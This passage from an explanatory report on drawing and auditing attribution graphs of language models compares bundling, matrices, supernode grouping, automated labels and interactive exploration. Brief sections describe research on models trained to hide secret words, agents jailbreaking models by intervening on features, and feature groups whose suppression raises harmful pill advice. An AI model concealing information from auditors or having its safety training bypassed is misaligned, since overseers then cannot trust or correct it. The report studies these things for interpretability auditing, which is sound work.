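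Two ambiguities remain. Lines that cross at a small angle are hard to follow, which is also true in unbundled drawings. Readers may also be unable to tell where a bundled edge starts and ends. For example, suppose a graph has a chain from "Dallas" through Texas and "say Austin" to the output, plus an edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" and another from Texas to the output. The method draws both extra edges along the chain, where they can look like a single direct edge from "Dallas" to the output, even though the graph has no such edge.

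The reverse can also happen. The Dallas circuit has a direct edge from "Dallas" to the output, and the only other path between them runs through Texas. In the fixed layout, where column width equals layer height, that path is less than 1 per cent longer than the straight line, so the software would bend the direct edge along the Texas route. This would hardly matter on a migration map, since the curve still joins the right places. But an auditor may be using the diagram to find out whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step or linked the two cities directly, and the method would draw both paths in nearly the same place.

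It is safer to merge only edges that share a source or a target. If every line in a bundle ends at "say Austin", then every source in the bundle affects "say Austin". Von Landesberger and colleagues also say that bundling works well mainly for flows from one origin or to one destination. Confluent drawing, a related but stricter method, extends this rule to groups by merging edges only where every source in a group connects to every target. It creates no false connections, but it also removes much less clutter.

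Even an accurate bundle can hide weights and signs. If the edges from Texas (+12) and Houston (−3) share one thick line into "say Austin", the reader can't see that they oppose each other. Positive and negative edges should always have separate bundles.

### Replacing the lines with a matrix

An adjacency matrix shows edges as cells instead of lines, so they cannot cross or overlap. Each node has a row and a column, and the cell where a source's row meets a target's column holds the weight of that edge. The software can print the weight and colour the cell by sign. If the nodes are in layer order, all the filled cells of an attribution graph lie on one side of the diagonal, because features affect only later layers.

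In the best-known experiment on matrices, from 2004, Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola had people do seven tasks on random graphs of up to 100 nodes and 3,600 edges. People did better with node-link diagrams on tasks about connections when the graphs were small and sparse. They did better overall with matrices on large, dense graphs, although matrices were poor for following long paths.

*Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations* (Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, 2017) tested 557 people online and found different results. It used one network of 258 cooking ingredients, with 1,090 edges between ingredients that often appear together in recipes. Participants could zoom and could highlight a node by pointing at it. Across 14 tasks, node-link diagrams were better for most questions about connections, including finding a node's neighbours, checking whether two nodes were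 connected and measuring the length of the shortest path. Matrices were better for estimating the number of clusters.

Matrix users spent less time on the shortest-path task because many of them gave up early. Okoe and colleagues suggest that matrices were also hard to use because readers had to trace along a row and a column to see which nodes an edge joined. Empty cells take up as much room as full ones, so people had to zoom in more to read the labels.

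Both experiments can be right, because their graphs contained very different proportions of their possible connections. Dividing the number of edges by the square of the number of nodes gives a rough measure of how full each matrix was.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Edges ÷ nodes² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okoe and colleagues' ingredients | 258 | 1,090 | 1.6% |
| Circuit diagram at the suggested size limit | 50 | 100 | 4% |
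| Example of a pruned attribution graph | 300 | 20,000 | 22% |
| Ghoniem and colleagues' largest graph | 100 | 3,600 | 36% |

A circuit diagram small enough to read is closer to the ingredients network, where node-link diagrams worked better than matrices. The larger pruned graph it came from is closer to the dense graphs, where matrices worked better. An auditor could therefore follow the main routes in a node-link diagram and look up details of the larger graph in a matrix, although a matrix of 300 nodes has 90,000 cells. This is an extrapolation, since neither experiment used attribution graphs.

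For many questions, a single column of the matrix is enough. Sorted by size, the inputs to "say Austin" are:

- Texas: +12
- "capital": +5
- Houston: −3
- Total: +14

Anyone can read this list, and it shows the competition between Texas and Houston better than two lines of different widths would. In a larger graph, the list should end with the sum of the inputs it leaves out, so the total is still correct.

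A list or matrix can also show indirect effects, using the influence values from the pruning step. The auditor can then look up that "Dallas" has an influence of 0.80 on the output, without tracing the routes between them. But that figure combines three routes, so the auditor still has to examine them separately to see whether the model used Texas.

| Auditor's question | Best display | Reason |
|---|---|---|
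| Which inputs mattered? | Ranked list | The software has already added up the paths |
| Is there an intermediate step? | Lines | The reader has to follow a route through several nodes |
| Do two routes compete? | Lines and a signed list | Lines show where the routes meet, and the list shows which is stronger |
| Is an expected cause absent? | Matrix or complete list | The reader can check the labels in order without losing their place |
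| Do two prompts use the same mechanism? | Two matrices in the same order | Matching edges are in matching cells |

In both experiments, node-link diagrams were better than matrices for following paths. Okoe and colleagues also cite a study by Alper and colleagues in which matrices were better for comparing weighted graphs. The evidence on competing routes is unclear. The closest of the 14 tasks was selecting all the common neighbours of two nodes, and Okoe and colleagues' paper lists the result as a win for node-link diagrams in one place and for matrices in another.

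A matrix also loses the positions of the nodes. *Visualising Geographically-Embedded Origin-Destination Flows* (Yang, 2018) describes the same trade-off for maps. Lines soon become cluttered, while a matrix can show more flows but not where the places are. Yang's solution, MapTrix, combines the two. An attribution graph doesn't need a hybrid, because a row label such as "Texas (on 'Dallas', layer 6)" contains everything the node's position would have shown.

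## Grouping and labelling features

Grouping features into supernodes can turn 50 nodes into seven boxes without deleting any features. It also involves more human judgement than pruning or layout, and a reader can't see grouping mistakes in the finished diagram.

### Building a supernode

Ameisen and colleagues needed supernodes because their features were often narrower than the concepts they wanted to discuss. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" was active on only some of the prompts, and the features seemed to get narrower as the transcoder got larger.

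Building a group by hand takes four steps. The example is the acronym prompt, which the model completes with "DAG".

1. **Read the evidence for each feature.** The interface shows the texts on which the feature is most active and the tokens it most strongly promotes and suppresses. This is often enough for features in early and late layers. For the more abstract ones in between, the analyst may also have to look at their neighbours in the graph.
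2. **Find the facet that matters on this prompt.** For the three "digital" features, this is the initial D.
3. **Check what the members do to later nodes.** Ameisen and colleagues generally want members to promote one another and to affect later nodes with the same sign. The three "digital" features all had positive edges to the same nodes.
4. **Name the group** after the facet its members share.

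A group's label may describe only a small part of what a feature in it responds to. In one diagram, the "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on the player's name. Including it was reasonable because the prompt had nothing to do with synergy, but nobody could guess from the box that the feature also responds to that word.

Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge. They also made many labelling mistakes on addition, where they could check each feature against every two-digit sum. For example, they mistook a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for a feature for any sum ending in 5 when they looked only at text examples. Auditors have no comparable set of known answers for checking features for refusal or deception, so they may never discover that they mislabelled one.

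### What a group can hide

The edge between two groups is usually the sum of the edges between their members. Suppose an analyst puts three features into a group called "US states", and these are their edges to "say Austin":

| Member | Edge to "say Austin" |
|---|---|
| Texas | +9 |
| Oklahoma | −4 |
| Louisiana | −3 |
| Group "US states" | +2 |

If the word "capital" has an edge of +5, the drawing will make the states look less important than that word, even though Texas is the strongest input. Intervening on the group would seem to confirm the mistake, because suppressing all three features would directly reduce the input to "say Austin" by only 2, while suppressing Texas alone would reduce it by 9.

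Checking signs in step 3 prevents this error, because Texas would get its own box. If the analyst has a good reason to keep the group together, the drawing should show two edges, +9 and −7, instead of their sum. Influence scores can help find such cases because they ignore minus signs. A group with a high influence score but a thin edge probably contains members with opposing effects.

Groups can also create routes that do not exist. Suppose the prompt is "My flight from Houston was late. The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A Texas feature is active on both "Houston" and "Dallas", which gives two nodes, and the analyst puts both into one "Texas" box. Suppose also that the graph has only these edges:

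- "Dallas" → Texas (on "Dallas")
- "Houston" → Texas (on "Houston")
- Texas (on "Houston") → "say Austin"

The grouped diagram shows a route from "Dallas" through Texas to "say Austin", but the only route to "say Austin" in the ungrouped graph starts at "Houston". An auditor who read only the grouped diagram would report the expected two-step reasoning, even though the model had used the wrong city. The auditor should therefore find at least one path through a group's individual members before relying on a route through that group.

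### Three ways to automate the work

Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that annotating one graph by hand can take one to two researcher-hours. At that rate, an auditor with 100 transcripts would need 100 to 200 hours before drawing any conclusions. Three automated methods published in 2026 each group features by a different kind of evidence.

**Written descriptions.** In the simplest method, from Patel and colleagues, GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential descriptions into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups. This costs about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one of about 585.

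The method found a group for the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one. In two of the other three graphs, it left the relevant features ungrouped, and in the third, pruning had removed them.

The method did much worse on arithmetic, where its groups did not reveal the separate routes for a sum's last digit and its rough size. Patel and colleagues tried about 200 addition prompts, and only 12 of the 1,885 resulting groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. About two-thirds of the names referred to symbols on the page, such as a digit or the plus sign. An auditor could see from a diagram with these labels that the model had read the numbers and produced an answer, but would learn little about how it added them.

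The method ignores each feature's layer, position and edges, so it can't check for false routes and can detect opposing effects only from the descriptions. It also instructs the language model to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the answer. This keeps the graph tidy, but in an audit of a loan decision, the model might discard an ethnicity group because the application never mentions ethnicity. An auditor who uses the method should also read the list of ungrouped features.

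*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by how they behave on related prompts. A language model writes four or five "probes", which resemble the original prompt but vary its concepts. Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles based on how it behaves on the probes: it responds to one particular word, responds to a family of related words, tracks a relationship, or promotes a word that is about to appear. Features with the same role and name form a group.

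Probes can correct a label that looks obvious. On the Dallas prompt, one feature was most active on "is", so an analyst might have dismissed it as a grammar feature. On the probes, it was also active on "the" and "as", and it was by far most active just before the word "capital". Birardi and Paulo's rules labelled it "Say (capital)".

They tested the groups by using them to change the model's answer. For example, they suppressed the Illinois groups on a prompt about Illinois, amplified the Texas groups, and checked whether the model now answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of the other 49 states with automated Texas groups and for 38 with human-made ones. Random features from the same layers never worked. The automated groups steered the model hardly any better than the human-made ones even though they were much larger, with 458 features in eight groups compared with 21 in five.

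The comparison covers only the Texas side of each swap, because no human-made groups existed for the other states. A swap counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked. In the wider tests, the success rate was 73 per cent for state capitals and 78 per cent for book authors, but 42 per cent for company founders and 19 per cent for painters. All the prompts tested two-step factual recall in one small model, Gemma-2-2B.

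An auditor can trace every assignment to a rule and a threshold, which is an advantage over asking a language model to sort the features. But Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on trial graphs and did not measure how much the groups change when the thresholds do.

**Causes and effects.** Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group units by what they do in the graph. They calculate how much each word of the prompt contributed to a unit's activity, and how much the unit contributed to each likely output. For any two units, they compare the inputs to get a similarity *I* and the outputs to get a similarity *O*. The combined score is

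similarity = 2 × I × O ÷ (I + O)

with negative values of *I* or *O* set to zero. Suppose two units respond to the same words (*I* = 0.9) but tend to push the answer in opposite directions (*O* = −0.3). A simple average would be 0.3, which might be enough to put them in the same group. The formula gives 0.

This largely solves the problem of the "US states" group. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of units within a group had opposite effects on every likely output. K-means, a standard clustering method, left 10 per cent of such pairs. These figures exclude pairs that oppose each other on only some outputs, so a group may still contain some conflict.

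On the Dallas prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Switching off a group of features labelled "Dallas Texas" cut this to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Switching off "not[southern capitals]", a group that opposes the answer, raised "Austin" to 98.4 per cent. Both changes were in the direction the labels implied.

The labels were less reliable on a prompt that sometimes leads the same model to give dangerous advice about taking pills. Without intervention, 28 per cent of its answers were harmful. The table shows the rate after Arora and colleagues switched off or doubled each of four groups.

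| Automatic label | Harmful when switched off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "ridiculous-to-introductory" | 12% | 90% |
| "medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
| "unsafe pill advice framing" | 56% | 38% |

The label "pills safety redirect" fits its results. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers, although its name suggests that it also protects the user. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. An auditor who trusted these last two labels would have recommended the wrong changes to the model. The percentages are rough because each condition had only 50 answers, but these differences are too large to be due to chance.

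### What a language model's score measures

Automated methods usually come with automated scores, and Patel and colleagues used two. In feature detection, a language model reads a description of a group and has to pick, from ten feature descriptions, the one whose feature belongs to the group. In text detection, it has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate the group's features.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
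|---|---|---|
| Human-made (15 graphs) | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automated, from the top 50 features (same graphs) | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automated, from all features (same graphs) | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Automated, arithmetic (20 graphs) | 87% | 70% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 50% |

The test does not show that the automated groups are clearer than the human ones, because it did not use the names that people had given their groups. A language model wrote new descriptions for all the groups, based on its descriptions of the individual features. This favours groups that were made from such descriptions. It penalises a human group based on an unusual facet, such as "starts with D", which a general description of the features would probably miss.

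The wrong options also came from features that the annotator had left ungrouped. A Texas feature is easier to distinguish from an unrelated feature than from an Oklahoma one, yet an auditor may need the finer distinction. Two other language models ranked the methods in much the same order, so the result was not specific to GPT-5 mini. Their rankings came from the same test, however, and share its limitations.

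The problem is clearest in the arithmetic groups, which scored 87 per cent on feature detection even though almost none of them named a mechanism. Patel and colleagues concluded that the scores measure whether a group is internally coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. A group called "digits" can therefore score well because it is coherent, even though it explains nothing.

ADAG's score has a similar limit. One language model describes a group, and another uses the description to predict how strongly each word drives the group or how the group affects each output. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. For eight groups in the Dallas circuit, an expert's descriptions of inputs averaged 0.78 and the first model's averaged 0.77. For descriptions of outputs, the expert's averaged 0.65 and the model's 0.81. But Arora and colleagues used the best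 of 20 attempts by the model, and a language model also made the predictions.

A description can score well because it is long and exact, but those same qualities may make it useless on a diagram. None of these tests had a person answer a question using the finished diagram. The scores are useful for removing incoherent groups before anyone reads the diagram, but measuring readability requires testing the diagram with readers.

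### Drawing the groups

A designer can replace the members of a group with one box, or leave them visible and draw a boundary around them. *Node, Node-Link, and Node-Link-Group Diagrams* (Saket, Simonetto and colleagues, 2014) tested the second option on 36 science and engineering students. Twelve saw only nodes, twelve saw nodes and links, and twelve saw nodes and links with each group in its own shaded region, like countries on a map. Colour showed group membership in all three versions. The graphs had 50, 100 or 200 nodes and one, two or four links per node.

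| Measure | Nodes and links | Nodes, links and regions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on network tasks, such as shortest paths | 79.5% | 83.3% |
| Time on network tasks | 23.8 s | 24.3 s |
| Time on group tasks | 13.4 s | 10.8 s |

People who saw the regions were 95 per cent accurate on questions about groups, significantly better than people who saw only nodes and links. The regions did not make it harder to find nodes or follow links. The paper states that the regions made network tasks significantly faster, but its average times do not support this.

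Most of the advantage of drawing group boundaries came from one task, finding the groups next to a given group. Saket and colleagues defined neighbours as groups that share a boundary, and only one version of the diagram drew boundaries. Colour alone worked nearly as well for deciding whether two nodes were in the same group.

An earlier experiment by Jianu and colleagues found the opposite for network tasks: people did better with coloured nodes than with regions. Saket and colleagues attribute the difference to clutter in the earlier experiment, where some groups were split into fragments and labels covered parts of the graph. Saket and colleagues kept each group in one piece and left out the group labels.

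An attribution graph with fixed positions is closer to Jianu and colleagues' case, because it can scatter the members of a group. A boundary around scattered members would also enclose unrelated nodes, so colour is a safer way to show groups in this layout. Regions suit the freed layout, where the software can put the members side by side. Neither experiment tested merged boxes, so they don't show whether people read a schematic better than the nodes it replaces.

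### Features or neurons

How much grouping a graph needs depends partly on its units. Several studies in 2026 reconsidered whether these should be learned features or neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that many earlier comparisons used the wrong baseline for neurons. An MLP layer calculates its neurons' activations, then mixes them to form its output. Researchers had often used this output as the baseline, which made circuits about 100 times larger than using the activations themselves. With the activations and a better way of ranking neurons, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the correct verb in sentences such as "The parents are". Circuits made of learned features were about the same size.

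Graphs of neurons have no error nodes, which matters most to an auditor who wants to show that a cause was absent. The graphs can still omit causes that act through attention, because this method also holds attention patterns fixed.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, which learn features from a layer's activity but don't replace its computation. Their result therefore does not show that neurons beat the transcoders in Anthropic's graphs. Ameisen and colleagues found that the features of both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders were much more interpretable than neurons, according to automated scores.

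The labelling evidence is also mixed. Patel and colleagues ran their method on both kinds of graph for the 100 capital-city prompts:

| Unit | Nodes per graph | Nodes placed in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 44.6 | 26.8 (60%) |
| Neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 (22%) |

Neuron graphs had to start with about three times as many nodes as transcoder graphs to get a similar number into groups, and they still lacked some useful groups. On a prompt about Burlington, for example, the neuron graph lacked the Vermont group found in the transcoder graph. Neurons are also harder to label because their activity can be positive or negative, and the two can mean different things.

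Tigges and colleagues got better labels by having AI agents run experiments on each neuron instead of reading a few examples. They studied a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and found that most neurons had either one computational role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several unrelated roles. A language model could use the labels to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. But this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text, so it doesn't show that a label could separate Texas from Oklahoma.

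Only one comparison used human judges, and its result supports neither side of this debate. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a user study of AlexNet, an image-recognition model. People found the model's principal components significantly more interpretable than its neurons. Principal components are combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in activity. The study is weak evidence about circuit diagrams because AlexNet is much older and simpler than a language model.

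For now, transcoder features are a better choice than neurons for a diagram that people will read, because more of them have clear labels. Neurons are still worth using as a check, especially if the route being examined passes through large error nodes. If the neuron graph and the transcoder graph show the same intermediate step, that step is less likely to be an artifact of the transcoder.

### Writing labels an auditor can check

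The most useful rule is to say separately what a feature responds to and what it promotes. These three features come from Patel and colleagues' graph for the Dallas prompt:

| Short label | Responds to | Promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Texas and its cities and counties | "Texas", "TX", "Texan" |
| say "governor" | State names and state officials | "governor" |
| say a capital city | Words such as "in" and "from" before a place name | "Washington", "Beijing" |

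The "governor" feature looks irrelevant to a question about capitals if the label gives only what it promotes. Its other column suggests that it was active because the prompt is about a state. Patel and colleagues tell their annotator to treat "say X" as the stronger claim and use it only when the evidence is consistent. They also keep "suppress X" separate from both "X" and "say X", and an auditor should too.

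When a label uses an ambiguous word, it should specify the sense. Another feature in the same graph responds to "capital" in texts about finance. If it were labelled simply "capital", it would look like part of the geographical reasoning. Labels that use alarming words need the same care. "Deception" might mean that a feature responds to stories about liars, promotes words such as "lie", or makes the model deceive people. Only the last would support an accusation that the model is deceptive, and text examples alone cannot show that a feature has this effect.

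Labels also need to show how uncertain they are. When Patel and colleagues gave a language model the evidence for one feature and ten descriptions, it chose the right description 80 per cent of the time. If a fifth of the labels are doubtful, a diagram that prints them all in the same confident type will mislead people. An auditor could mark each group as:

- **Read**, if someone has only looked at the examples and promoted tokens.
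- **Probed**, if its features behaved as expected on related prompts.
- **Tested**, if changing its activity in the model had the effect that the label predicts.

A test of a labelled group should check for a specific predicted change in the answer, such as from "Austin" to "Springfield", and should be repeated on random features from the same layers. Weakening the original answer is not enough, because in three of Birardi and Paulo's four subject areas, random features weakened it more than the labelled groups did.

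The reader must be able to see which features each box contains. An interactive diagram can list them when the reader clicks on the box, and a printed one can list them in an appendix. The list should give each feature's layer, token, text examples and edges to later nodes, and should include the features that nobody grouped. A box could then carry the label "Texas: 5 features, 1 with mixed meanings, tested", and an auditor who doubted it could look up the mixed feature.

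## Exploring the graph interactively or through an AI assistant

An auditor using an interactive graph can start from the model's answer and open a few nodes at a time, which keeps the view simple even if the graph is large. But the auditor has to decide where to look, and someone who looked elsewhere might have reached a different conclusion.

### A session on the Dallas graph

The circuit-tracer library and the website Neuronpedia have nearly the same interface, with four panes. One shows the pruned graph. Another lists the nodes that most affect the selected node and the nodes it most affects. A third shows evidence about the selected feature, including the texts on which it is most active. The fourth holds the nodes the user has chosen to keep.

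Hanna and colleagues published a finished subgraph for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". An auditor could build one like it in seven steps:

1. **Start at the output.** Clicking on "Austin" brings up the nodes that affect it most.
2. **Read the whole list.** The auditor notes what promotes "Austin" and what works against it before following either.
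3. **Follow one input back.** If the auditor clicks on a Texas feature in layer 20, the list changes to that feature's own inputs.
4. **Open its examples.** If the texts have nothing to do with Texas, the label is wrong and the auditor can edit it.
5. **Pin it.** Clicking with the Ctrl or Cmd key held down adds the node to the fourth pane.
6. **Go back for the other inputs,** and continue until the routes reach the words of the prompt.
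7. **Group the pinned nodes.** Holding G while clicking merges nodes into a supernode, which the auditor can name.

The published subgraph has 26 nodes: the output, the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and 22 features. Nineteen of the features are in five groups, and the largest group, Texas, has six. The layer-20 Texas feature appears twice, on "Dallas" inside the Texas group and on "is" outside any group. Someone who looked only at the groups could miss that the feature was also active on "is", the last word, where the model produces its answer.

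Each control saves the reader from having to remember something:

| Control | What the reader no longer has to remember |
|---|---|
| List of strongest inputs and outputs | Which of the many lines at a node matter most |
| Evidence pane | What feature 15589 in layer 20 responds to |
| Pinning | Which nodes seemed important earlier in the search |
| Grouping and naming | Which nodes do the same job |
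| Saved link | What the diagram looked like in the last session |

The labels that appear when a user hovers over a node are convenient but can mislead. For example, the Dallas subgraph includes feature 5943 from layer 21. Neuronpedia's older labelling method described this feature as a mix of locations, political words and code, according to *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025). A newer method labelled it "cities", and Hanna and colleagues put it in a group named "capital cities / say a capital city". An auditor who saw only the oldest label would probably have skipped the feature.

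Users can also test a subgraph without leaving the page. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes two tests on the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the "capital" group changed the answer to "Texas", and suppressing the Texas group changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York. The two-step explanation predicts both results, since the model should stop at the state without the second step and name a different state's capital without Texas. Lin calls this strong evidence but not proof.

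Hanna and colleagues also swapped one state for another by multiplying the activity of the Texas features by −4 and that of the California features by 10. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 per cent. The test shows that the model can use a representation of the state to choose a capital. Because the settings are extreme, it does not show how much the original answer depended on that representation.

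### What experiments say about interaction

The experiments described earlier suggest that interaction helps. Bae and Watson's participants, who saw each valid step highlighted, could follow routes through much larger graphs than people could in the 2020 experiment, which had no interaction.

Highlighting probably explains part of this difference, but the 2020 task was also harder. Since everyone in Bae and Watson's experiment had the highlighting, the results can't show how much it helped.

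Filtering should help for the same reason as pruning, and it carries the same risk of hiding a cause that is spread across many nodes. Studies in which people opened a large graph piece by piece provide little evidence on this, because they often didn't report how many nodes people saw at once.

Linked panes, where a click in one changes the others, should reduce how much the reader has to remember, but they also make the reader look back and forth. None of these experiments measured whether the benefit outweighs the drawback.

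These experiments did not test how people weigh positive against negative inputs, or how they decide that they have searched enough to call a cause absent. Interaction may make that decision harder, because an unexamined node that would be visible in a static drawing may be hidden by a filter or, on a long prompt, be off the edge of the screen. Neuronpedia lets users spread out graphs of more than 16 tokens and scroll through them sideways, which makes the nodes easier to select but puts some of them out of sight.

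*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing a little at first and more on request. It cites studies in which explanations worked particularly well when users had asked for them. It also cites evidence that explanations often do little to stop people relying too much on an AI system, though designs that make people think before seeing an explanation can help. Auditors could do this by writing down what they expect to find before opening a node. The studies were about AI explanations in general, so the benefit for circuit diagrams is a guess.

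### How the search shapes the conclusion

The most natural way to explore is to click on the strongest input, then on that node's strongest input, and so on. This can miss the strongest route. The shares below are invented:

| Edge | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|
| "say a capital" → output | 0.5 |
| Texas → output | 0.4 |
| "capital" → "say a capital" | 0.2 |
| "Dallas" → Texas | 0.9 |

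The auditor would begin with "say a capital", because it has the largest share of the output. It has many weak inputs, the largest of which is the word "capital". The route from that word has a strength of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The route from "Dallas" through Texas has a strength of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, but the auditor would have missed it by clicking "say a capital" first. They could cite only real edges and still report that the model reacted mainly to the word "capital".

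Opening too many nodes creates the opposite problem. Suppose one in 20 irrelevant features appears to fit the auditor's theory by chance. An auditor who opens 60 irrelevant features will find three such matches on average, and has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the auditor reports only the features that appear to fit, readers can't tell whether those features support the theory or match it by chance.

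The choice of features can also change the explanation a reader draws from the graph. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) traces a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refused requests, then complied, and finally produced degenerate text. The researchers started at the degenerate text and followed the most significant edges back by hand. With features learned from whole turns of the conversation, they found a chain from AI safety, nuclear weapons and domination, through a feature for detecting adversarial prompts, to the final output. With features learned from single tokens, the same procedure led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON".

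The researchers present the first graph as the better one. It is easier to believe, but a person chose its edges and grouped its features, and people can easily read a story about AI safety into a conversation about nuclear weapons. Suppressing the adversarial-prompt feature and checking whether the model still degenerated would be a stronger test than the story's coherence.

### Making an exploration repeatable

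To check a conclusion, a second auditor needs to see how the first one reached it. The interface helps by storing the diagram's state in the web address. The link to the Dallas subgraph contains the pruning threshold (0.6), the 26 pinned nodes, and the members and names of the five groups, so anyone who opens it sees the same arrangement.

The link doesn't record which nodes the analysts opened and rejected, or why. It is also less useful if the accompanying text describes it inaccurately. Hanna and colleagues write that they used a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features for this graph. But all the feature numbers in the link are below 16,000, as they would be in the smaller per-layer transcoders that Neuronpedia also offers, and feature 5943 in layer 21 matches the "cities" feature that Lin describes from that set. The link therefore seems to open a different graph from the one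 described in the text. The prompt in the chart of the Sacramento test is also worded differently from the one in its caption.

Neither discrepancy casts much doubt on the finding, since Lin's tests and Patel and colleagues' 100 prompts both support it. Still, a second auditor would not know which transcoder or prompt to use. Discrepancies like these can also occur in an audit, since they occurred in a published paper about a toy question.

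An audit should come with a log as well as a link to the graph. The log should give the exact prompt, the model and transcoder versions, the thresholds, every node the auditor opened, and why they kept or dropped it. It should give thresholds as numbers rather than "default settings", because the example code in Hanna and colleagues' paper prunes edges at 0.95 while a published version of their package defaults to 0.98. The log should also copy the labels, since the website can change them later.

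A fixed order of questions makes it harder to steer the search towards a favourite answer:

1. Which explanations are possible, and what would each one predict in the graph? The auditor writes this down before opening it.
2. What are the ten strongest inputs to the output? The auditor opens all ten, including the dull ones.
3. Where does each of them lead? The auditor applies the same cutoff to every route and ranks whole routes, not single edges.
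4. Do any nodes match the rival explanations? The auditor searches for them by name, including among the pruned nodes.
5. Which intervention would prove the favoured explanation wrong? The auditor writes down the expected result, then runs the test.

Two auditors can follow this list separately and compare the nodes they pinned. A simple way to measure agreement is to divide the number of nodes both pinned by the number that at least one pinned. If one pins 26 nodes, the other pins 22, and they share 16, the agreement is 16 ÷ 32 = 0.5. If agreement is low, they should compare routes before anyone signs the report. Neither is necessarily wrong, because near-duplicate features can stand in for one another.

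### Letting an AI system do the reading

All this takes hours per graph, so researchers have started to use AI systems for it. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) uses a team of AI agents to answer questions about a model in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. The agents move from node to node through the attribution graph, much as a person would by clicking. They have a "skill" for each kind of task, made up of written instructions and tools, such as one for changing a feature's activity. A new kind of task requires a new skill but no extra training.

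Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks related to safety:

- **Finding spurious features.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The agents had to detect when a probe's circuit relied on something irrelevant, as a probe for profession might rely on gender.
- **Uncovering hidden knowledge.** The agents had to get secrets out of models that other researchers had trained to keep them.
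- **Jailbreaking.** The agents had to get past a model's safety training by intervening on its features.

On all three tasks, Circuit Oracle roughly matched or beat task-specific methods that do not use the graph. This is a good result for a general-purpose tool, but it is weaker evidence that the agents read the graph correctly, because capable agents with good tools might succeed without paying much attention to the edges. Rerunning the agents with shuffled edges would help settle this, because if they did just as well, they could not have been relying on the routes.

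An auditor needs a circuit to learn why a model gave an answer, but may not need one to learn what the model is hiding. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. Its method, which uses no graph, identifies clusters of internal activity that appeared only after this training. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one such cluster had the secret word among its four closest tokens.

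Testing AI assistants on well-known circuits doesn't reliably show whether they can read a graph. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an AI system that appeared competitive with human experts on six published circuit analyses. On closer examination, the experts' explanations were sometimes subjective or incomplete, and the AI could have remembered or guessed the published findings. The Dallas graph would be a poor test for the same reason, because any current model could explain that Dallas leads to Texas and Texas to Austin without opening the graph. A better test would use an unpublished prompt, or a graph altered to remove the Texas route, to check whether the assistant still reports the route because it expects to find it.

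AI systems can also choose which graphs a person reads. Patel and colleagues automatically grouped the features in 1,000 graphs of completions of Wikipedia text, then had a language model flag the interesting ones for human review. No auditor could read 1,000 graphs, so something like this will be necessary, but the AI may fail to flag graphs that contain problems. If it flags 50, and a person checks 30 of the other 950 at random and finds no problems, up to about 9 per cent of the unflagged graphs (around 90) could still contain one, at 95 per cent confidence.

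### When the auditor sees only the summary

Franco and colleagues traced attention in GPT-2 on sentences about two people's names, and the resulting graphs averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges. For the last step, drawing the schematics for their paper, they gave Claude the traced graph and its edge labels, and Claude helped produce a shorter version with the most salient paths. They disclosed this in the paper and supplied interactive versions so that readers could audit the circuits.

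AI also wrote the labels. Gemini 3 Flash wrote those in the figures after reading texts in which each signal was strong. One important label, "second item in a parallel pair", is used to explain how GPT-2 picks out Kelly in a sentence about Jack and Kelly. But most of the ten texts printed as evidence are computer code, mathematics or biochemistry, such as a function with inputs named "arr1" and "arr2". The label may well be right, since the second name and the second variable both come second in a pair. But someone who sees only the figure would not know that the label rests on this analogy.

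Franco and colleagues tested their automatic labels by asking another AI model to distinguish texts that matched a signal from random ones. The median accuracy was 70 per cent for GPT-2 and 60 per cent for Gemma-2 2B, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, a different model wrote the labels in that test, so the scores don't apply directly to the labels in the figures. The researchers call the interpretations suggestive.

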